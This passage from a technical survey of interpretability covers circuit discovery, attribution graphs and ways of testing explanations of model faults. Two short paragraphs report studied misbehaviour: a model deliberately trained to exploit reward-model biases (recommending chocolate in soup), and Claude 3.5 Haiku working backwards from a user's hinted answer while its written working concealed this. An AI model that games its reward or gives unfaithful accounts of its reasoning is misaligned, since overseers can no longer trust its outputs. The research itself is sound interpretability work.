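3. If the output probabilities change by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
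4. Work back towards the input in this way, and drop any component that no longer has an edge leading out of it.

The edges that remain are the circuit. A smaller τ keeps more of them. Since the algorithm tests each deletion separately, small changes can add up. For example, 500 deletions that each change the output by 0.001 may together change it by 0.5. The result can also depend on the order of the tests. If either of two routes is enough to produce a wrong answer, deleting the first has no effect, and the second then becomes essential. The circuit will contain only the second route, and repairing it may leave the fault in place.

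ACDC is slow because every test needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the importance of all the edges at once. It applies the gradient shortcut from activation patching to connections:

score(u → v) = (xᵤ − xᵤ′) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here xᵤ and xᵤ′ are the outputs of node u on the working and corrupted prompts, and the gradient measures how the task score L responds to a small change in the input of node v. EAP has the same errors as attribution patching. The variant EAP-IG reduces them by averaging the gradient over m points between the two prompts.

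For the attention head discussed earlier, whose match score moves from −6 to 6, a single slope gave an estimate of 0.03 instead of 0.995. The average slope at −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6 is 0.082, and multiplying this by the score's change of 12 gives 0.98. Even so, Khadka cites evidence from EAP-IG's developers that the method's scores correlate only weakly with the true effect of removing an edge.

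### A search that carries over to new behaviours

ACDC and EAP-IG start afresh for every behaviour, but Khadka trained a reusable search procedure called MechRL. It is a small network that takes the graph as input and selects which edges to cut, up to 30 at a time, and when to stop. Training rewarded it for making the circuit smaller and penalised it heavily if the circuit's output drifted too far from the full model's. EAP-IG first reduced the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges to keep the choice manageable.

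All the experiments used GPT-2 small. The 12 training tasks were variations on IOI, later years and Python documentation. Khadka then applied the trained policy to seven behaviours it was not trained on, such as choosing a pronoun, completing an acronym and naming a capital city. For six of these, earlier researchers had identified 44 important components in total, and the policy's circuits included 42 of them. In the comparison below, a circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full model's output probabilities exactly, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge cut. Each method had to find a circuit that scored at least 0.9.

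| Behaviour | ACDC, edges | ACDC, model runs | EAP-IG, edges | MechRL, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 3,000 (just missed 0.9) | 290 |
| Capital city | 113 (reached only 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (reached only 0.89) | 650 (reached only 0.89) |

EAP-IG works well when a few edges account for most of the effect and badly when the mechanism is spread out. Recall of a capital city, the task most like a factual error, was difficult for all three methods. ACDC and MechRL did not reach 0.9, and neither did EAP-IG when it scored edges by the logit difference, as in the table. EAP-IG reached 0.92 when it scored them by the change in all the output probabilities, but it needed 3,000 edges.

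MechRL used about 2,500 runs per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300 over the ten behaviours in the full comparison. But training the policy took around 600,000 runs, so MechRL would have to be used on about 100 new behaviours before it saved runs overall. For the seven new behaviours, the circuits in the comparison also needed about 40,000 runs each of extra training, which cancels the saving. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can be learned and transferred, not that it reduces total computing. A person must still work out what each component does. MechRL is also limited to a list of 3,000 edges, so Khadka had to leave out the circuit for repeating earlier sequences, which needed about 16,000.

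### Circuits from recorded activations

Individual tests become hopeless when the nodes are features. Two layers with 16,384 features each have more than 268 million possible connections. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and looks for a small set of earlier features that predicts each later one:

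minimise ‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ Σ|A|

The matrices Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer. Each entry of A is the strength of one possible connection, and the penalty λ pushes most entries to zero.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Sixteen were synthetic and the other was IOI. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, but it took 16 seconds per task while EAP-IG took 49. Most of its mistakes were missing edges. The comparison used ordinary components, so it doesn't establish how accurate the method is on features, for which nobody has a correct answer.

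The regression is fast but can mislead, because two features may rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Yin and colleagues used 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications to trace which features in GPT-2 small mattered for judging grammar. One path followed the idea of "-self" words through five layers. Another joined a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature. They call this link a spurious correlation, which probably arose because the two ideas often occurred in the same sentence. An investigator would have to patch the connection to find out whether such a link is the model's own mistake or exists only in the regression.

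The largest model they studied was Gemma-2-9B, but they examined only one layer of it and did not trace a circuit. They had trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession correlated with gender. Its accuracy on balanced test data was 70.8%. They ranked the layer's features, picked out by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier. Finding the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an older method based on interventions, though neither figure includes the time people spent reading the features. A sparse probe on the same features reached 95.0%, so little of the final accuracy depended on this particular method.

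### Putting the methods in one toolkit

Most discovery methods need a matched corrupted prompt for each example, and researchers have prepared such pairs for only a few standard tasks. An engineer with a list of wrong answers therefore usually has to create the pairs first. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that can build them from a user's own table of questions and answers. Two of its 13 discovery algorithms don't need pairs. The library can also pass a circuit on to tools that prune, edit or fine-tune the model.

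CircuitKIT can load more than 200 model designs, including models with several billion parameters, so it makes circuit discovery much easier to try on a large model. Six of its algorithms have worked on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default. The other seven have passed tests only on IOI in GPT-2, the hand-made example from 2022.

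### A map of one answer

Each of these methods usually returns one circuit for a whole task. Someone investigating a particular wrong answer may need a map of that answer alone. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call such a map an attribution graph, and build it in five steps:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the neuron blocks with readable features. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the blocks at that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for the blocks gives a replacement model.
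2. Run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads attend, and freeze those patterns in the replacement.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real block's. The node supplies the difference.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total before its threshold applies.
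5. Prune the graph, and group features with similar roles.

Without the error nodes, the replacement model only roughly copies the original. With the best transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only on the prompt being traced. An error node has no readable meaning and no incoming edges, so it can't be interpreted or traced back any further.

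Suppose that the graph for the asthma model's wrong answer, "low", had these edges:

| Node | Incoming edges | Share of the total size |
|---|---|---|
| Output "low" | "low risk" +3.0, "pneumonia" −1.0, error +1.0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Feature "low risk" | "asthma" +1.6, error +0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The shares ignore the signs. The influence of "asthma" on the answer is the product of the shares along its path, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The error nodes have 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. For a full graph, with the shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

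A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The mistake is the positive edge from "asthma" to "low risk", where a sound model would have a negative edge or none. The investigator can now test this connection, but almost a third of the influence comes from error nodes that nobody can interpret.

Real graphs are far larger, with millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. On one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that readable features accounted for all the important inputs. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In the published diagrams, a box labelled "Texas" may stand for many features that someone judged to have the same role in the prompt being traced.

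### A wrong citation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their cases is an ordinary factual error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write.

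The wrong title is a plausible guess, since Karpathy works in the same field. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model guessed at all. When they asked about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

The researchers began with simpler questions, such as which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which declined to answer. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "basketball".

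On the Karpathy question, several of the same "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features respond to a familiar name, and they suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal even though the answer itself was not familiar. The error therefore began before the model chose a title. Turning the "known" features down far enough made the model decline to answer. When they were turned up on the question about the less famous researcher, the model invented a paper.

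Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Most of these experiments required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and one prediction failed. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan question should have made the model refuse, but it did not. Still, the graph located the error in a place that a developer would not suspect from the answer alone, and correcting only the list of Karpathy's papers would leave the cause untouched.

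### Shortcuts and parallel routes

Graphs can also show whether the model reached an answer by the expected steps. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Both routes give the correct answer here, but a direct connection like this could produce a wrong answer when the usual association doesn't hold. Correcting the intermediate step would then fix only one of the routes.

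In another case, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, after the user suggested that the final answer was 4. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this value came from features for 4 and for division by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint, though its written working did not show this. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model used the hint, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to.

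A third case comes from a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing the scoring system's biases contributed to the answer, but a stronger route ran directly from general cooking features to "chocolate". Reversing the bias features was enough to change this answer to "vegetables", even though the stronger route remained in place.

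### Why most prompts did not yield a useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They caution that this figure is hard to measure precisely, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers also chose prompts that interested them, so the rate could be higher or lower for faults that users report.

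Many of the failures come from the frozen attention patterns. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier but not that an attention head attended to that name because "Aunt" came before it. Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked when the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the label of option B without explaining how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Tom Lieberum and colleagues had studied this step in 2023 by examining the attention heads of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, directly.

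Tracing also fails on unusual prompts, because a transcoder has features only for what was common enough in its training. Obscure names and garbled text therefore produce graphs full of error nodes. When a user asked in scrambled letters for malicious code, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to the words in the prompt.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also lists failures on prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of internal steps, and on answers whose reasoning is spread over several sentences, because each graph explains a single token. It is also difficult to explain why a model did not do something, such as refuse a request, because the explanation depends on inactive features, which the graphs leave out. The researchers could explain the Karpathy case because they could compare it with similar questions that the model had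 declined to answer.

These limits matter more for finding faults than for studying models in general. The failures a developer would most want to explain include harmful answers that the model should have refused, errors on rare inputs and mistakes in long pieces of reasoning.

### Newer and larger models

Later work addresses some of these limits. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reduces the amount to explain by graphing only what a reasoning model computes differently from its base model. This suits a fault that appeared after further training.

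Researchers have also applied the method to models that work with images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters that accepts images, and relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to a model that generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so explaining a whole faulty picture would require many graphs.

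The size of the graphs still limits this work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether models prepare for words they will write later, traces only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Labelling the features is another bottleneck, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do it. This produced useful labels and groups for 15 graphs from one model, but the procedure ignored each feature's layer and position and the connections between features.

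Graphs built from neurons would have no error nodes for the neuron blocks, because neurons reproduce each block exactly. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that a limited set of strongly active neurons gave worse graphs than transcoders did. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons need no more active units than SAE features, which makes neuron graphs more attractive. Tigges and colleagues have since traced connections between neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters, but mainly to describe what individual neurons do. Neuron graphs would still have the problem of frozen attention, so they could show that the model copied "Sally" without showing why.

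## Checking that an explanation is right

A circuit or an attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a network reaches an answer. An engineer who acts on a wrong one may change parts of the model that have nothing to do with the fault, or block one route to the wrong answer and leave another open. Researchers test these hypotheses in several ways, but a wrong explanation can easily pass some of the tests.

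### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria and applied them to their own circuit for the name task. Each criterion uses F, the average logit difference over a set of prompts. F(M) is the score of the full model M. F(C) is the score when the circuit C works normally and every component outside it outputs only its average over other prompts. C \ K is the circuit with a set of its components, K, also replaced by their averages.

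A circuit is faithful if it performs nearly as well as the whole model, which makes this gap small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Switching off the same components should then have the same effect on the circuit as on the model, so this difference should be small for every set K inside C:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

It is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. For every component v, there should be some K for which switching off v as well makes a large difference:

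|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

In the invented asthma model, the behaviour to explain is the wrong answer, so the score here is the logit of "low" minus the logit of "high". Suppose that components A1 and A2 form one route to the answer, and B1 and B2 form another. Each route needs both its components. The average score is 2.0 in the full model, where both routes work, 1.8 when only one works, and 0 when neither does. Component X does nothing.

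| Proposed circuit | Score alone | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Minimality score of its least useful component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2, X | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The circuit with only A1 and A2 reproduces 90% of the score, so it would pass most tests of faithfulness. But switching off A1 lowers the circuit's score to 0 and the model's only to 1.8, because the other route still works. If an engineer repaired A1 and A2, the model would still answer "low".

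The minimality test identifies X as irrelevant. The four-component circuit also shows why the formula needs K. Switching off A1 alone lowers the score only from 2.0 to 1.8, which makes A1 look unimportant, but if B1 is already off, switching off A1 lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.

Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 against the model's full score of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Its 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small incompleteness scores. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, adding one head at a time, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a gap of only about 0.1, so it looked more faithful than the fuller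 circuit, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

The 87% also depends on the neuron blocks, which the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and let the neuron blocks work normally. When they switched off all the neuron blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

An explanation can also gain support by predicting a new failure. Since the circuit works by detecting which name appears twice, a prompt that repeats both names should make it fail. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence with the other name did not raise the error rate, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

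### Comparing with chance

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a wrong explanation would score. Khadka replaced each discovered circuit with a random set of connections of the same size. The random set did not reproduce the behaviour, so not just any circuit of that size would do. Barez and colleagues recommend the same control when an investigator removes components. If removing four suspected components lowers a score by 2.0, but removing four random ones lowers it by 1.7, the experiment is only weak evidence that the suspected components are responsible.

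Another control is to apply the whole method to an untrained network. If it gives similar results there, the results from the trained network are not evidence about what that network learned.

This idea became prominent through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Many are built from the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

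Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network's parameters were random, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed, and a map that looks the same whatever the network has learned cannot help anyone debug it. Some other methods misled more subtly. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after much of the network was random, although the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched the original map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which does not use the network, produces similar pictures.

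However, the result of this test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, used artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation also passed. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a map is correct, and a method that fails on one set of images may still be useful on others.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

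*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of control to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions picked out the tokens that activated the features.

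The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smaller ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate. A network with random parameters still carries information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks were tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less specific to single tokens in later layers. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence of a learned computation, especially if it responds to only one word.

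In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network intact and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, each feature kept a random direction throughout training. In another, the direction could move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Successful editing is usually stronger evidence than a readable description, but here it did not distinguish restricted SAEs from ordinary ones either.

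They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many each SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of them, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance. The best design found 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features. This seriously limits the search for faults that appear only in unusual contexts, because features for rare triggers are among the most likely to be missing.

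### Several circuits for one behaviour

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all.

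These explanations can describe different procedures. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both procedures give the same answers, but a person repairing the network would look for different intermediate steps depending on which one it used.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, so these counts don't carry over directly. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

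*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the overlap between two circuits in a way that works for language models. The overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each has 100 connections and they share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Two circuits can both be faithful and have nothing in common. In the asthma model, A1 and A2 make one such circuit and B1 and B2 make the other, and each is 90% faithful.

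Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this when it varied the statistics of the input but kept the task fixed. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This is a reasonable standard for repairs, as long as the investigator has checked whether other parts of the network can produce the same behaviour. If two explanations name different parts, the investigator can change one set and leave the other alone to test whether a repair needs both.

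### Scores that depend on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the name circuit with small changes to the procedure. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular positions in the text. Cutting individual connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they used averages at particular positions. Scores were lower when they took replacement activations from another prompt instead of using averages, and when they made replacements at every position instead of only particular ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

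The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both methods hide the circuit's failure to match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit, too, was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

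Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Replacing a component's activations with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for studying how the model determines that a name should come next, and averages for studying only how it chooses between names. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts can be defined only if the investigator also specifies how to switch off the rest of the model.

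*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components. The components can then use connections that aren't in the explanation, which can inflate the score. Keeping only the connections in the explanation, when that is possible, is a stricter test and a fairer one for a claim about connections.

The worse of two circuits can also have the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares the scores of equal-sized circuits, made by editing known ones, with how well they performed on new prompts. The higher-scoring circuit sometimes performed substantially worse, whether the replacement activations were zeros, averages or values from other prompts. A small difference in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason to choose between two explanations.

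Explanations may also fail on prompts unlike those used to find them. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work from 2024 in which circuits did poorly on prompts chosen to challenge them. It also reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary.

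*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the connections. One circuit found on sentences with two names scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three names. The drop is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because a score of 0.07 means the circuit hardly worked even on the two-name sentences.

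These choices become a practical problem when someone submits an explanation as evidence that a model is safe. *Explanation Multiplicity* argues that certification would require a standard that specifies how to do the analysis. Otherwise, an analyst could choose a defensible procedure that gives a convenient result.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A benchmark can remove some of this freedom by fixing the prompts, the replacements and the scoring. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its main tasks are the name task, simple arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

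One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit explains, using the logit difference as the score and the network with every component replaced as the baseline. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and faithfulness is plotted against size. The area between this curve and a horizontal line at 1 measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so a smaller area is better. A separate score, the area under the curve, is higher for methods that find the components that help performance.

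Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the distance measure for the language models. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between two prompts, and the version that varies the model's inputs performed best overall. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name task, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Patching every connection individually measures each effect exactly, but it was not always the best method. On the name task it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.49 for a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and testing connections one at a time can't show how they work together.

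The other part starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model follows and tests whether a method can find where the model stores an intermediate result. When adding 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a 1. If a model does the same, replacing the stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method scores well if such swaps have the predicted effects.

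The best method here was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that produce the predicted output when swapped. For the position of the correct option in simple multiple-choice questions, it averaged 77% across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63% for selecting from the raw activations and 51% for selecting SAE features. These results do not settle the argument about readable neurons, because the raw activations came from the residual stream, not from the neuron blocks that Cammarata studied.

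None of the methods found convincing evidence that the models carry a 1 when adding. The models may not add in this way, or the carry may take a form that these methods can't find. Even if distributed alignment search had found a carried 1, that would not prove the models use one, because the hypothesis is part of the method's training. Méloux and colleagues describe a 2023 warning that such interventions can activate pathways the model does not normally use. Defenders replied that the explanations still predict and control behaviour.

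Entries to a competition based on the benchmark improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and more flexible, non-linear ways of dividing up activations helped to find intermediate results. This extra flexibility carries the same risk as in a probe.

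The benchmark's most important omission for finding faults is that the part on locating intermediate results excludes every prompt the model answers wrongly. Mueller and colleagues suggest covering failures in future. For now, a high score shows that a method can locate a step in a correct calculation, but it's uncertain how well the method would locate a mistaken step.

### A framework with five dimensions

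Barez and colleagues propose a broader set of tests, because a single score can hide so much. Their framework covers five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the investigator checks | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match real effects | Compare each score with the result of patching that component |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the named parts account for | Count the prompts on which changing them matters |
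| Stability | Whether the finding survives irrelevant changes | Repeat with new random seeds, settings and wordings |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Remove them, isolate them, and test other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without it |

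"Completeness" here is closer to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, so a reader comparing claims needs to check which definition applies. Their stricter idea of completeness has its nearest equivalent in the test of necessity:

necessity = 1 − (score without the parts / full score)

sufficiency = score of the parts alone / full score

For A1 and A2 in the asthma model, sufficiency is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, but necessity is 1 − 1.8/2.0, or 0.1. A difference this large suggests that the model has a second route. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

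Specificity is the effect on the behaviour of interest divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If removing all four useful components changes the asthma score by 2.0 and the scores for three unrelated diseases by a total of 0.5, specificity is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. The result depends on which other behaviours the investigator thought to include.

The proposed measure of stability across wordings can also overstate stability. It divides the square of the average effect by the average of the squared effects. If removing a component changes the answer by 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2 on three wordings of the same prompt, the result is 0.73, which seems fairly stable even though the component hardly mattered in one wording.

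The framework does not rank methods. Barez and colleagues accept that other measures may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that running every test may take too much compute on large models. The last dimension also requires studies with people, which are slow and expensive.

### Questions to ask about a claimed fault

A reader who has to judge somebody else's claim can ask:

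1. What exactly is the faulty behaviour, and on which prompts did the investigator measure it?
2. Did changing the named parts change the wrong answer as predicted, or did the investigator only observe that they were active?
3. How much of the behaviour do the parts produce alone, and how much remains without them? A high figure for both suggests that another route exists.
4. What score did random parts of the same number get, and what does the method find in a network with random parameters?
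5. Does the result survive another reasonable way of replacing activations?
6. Does it hold for new wordings and for prompts designed to break it, and how much do individual results vary around the average?
7. What happened to behaviours that should have stayed the same?
8. Has the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had already seen?

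## How the work grows with the size of the model

People who say that these methods handle mostly simple models may mean that a search takes too much computing, that too many parts contribute to a single answer, that a more capable model does more things than anybody can check, or that a correct explanation is too long for a person to use. These problems grow at different rates as models get larger.

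### Computing cost

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The cost of a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one run of Chinchilla takes about 560 times as much computing as one run of GPT-2 small. The cost of a search also depends on how many runs it needs. These are the figures for one pair of prompts:

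| Search | Runs, GPT-2 small | Runs, Chinchilla | Growth in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each head alone | 144 | 5,120 | About 20,000-fold |
| Patch every pair of heads | 10,296 | 13.1 million | About 720,000-fold |
| Estimate every head's effect from gradients | 3 | 3 | About 560-fold |

Patching every pair is infeasible at this size. The compute needed for the gradient estimate grows only in proportion to the model's size, but the estimate can miss a decisive attention head, and an investigator without enough compute for a full sweep is less likely to notice. As models grow, thorough checking therefore becomes difficult before searching becomes impossible.

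### What carried over to a model with 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose Chinchilla because earlier circuit studies had used far smaller models. They looked at how it answers questions from MMLU, a collection of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. A smaller model would not have been suitable, because the version with 7 billion parameters scored only 26% when it had to name the letter of the right option, and guessing gives 25%. It scored 32% when judged on the text of the options instead. Chinchilla scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller model apparently knew some answers but could not turn an answer into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter, not how it knows the answer.

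They began with a cheap shortcut. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so multiplying that output by the matrix that converts the stream into token scores gives the component's direct contribution to each letter. One run per prompt is enough for all 5,120 heads and 80 neuron blocks. If d is a component's contribution to a letter, the part that favours that letter over the others is

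net effect on A = d(A) − [d(A) + d(B) + d(C) + d(D)] / 4.

A head that adds 3 to A and 1 to each of the other letters has a net effect of 1.5 on A. A head that adds 3 to all four has a net effect of zero, because it helps the model answer with a letter but not choose which one.

Over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers could then run activation patching, the compute-intensive test, on 45 components instead of 5,200. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The most informative heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy it to the output. They identify that option using information that an earlier head carries from the option's text to the last token.

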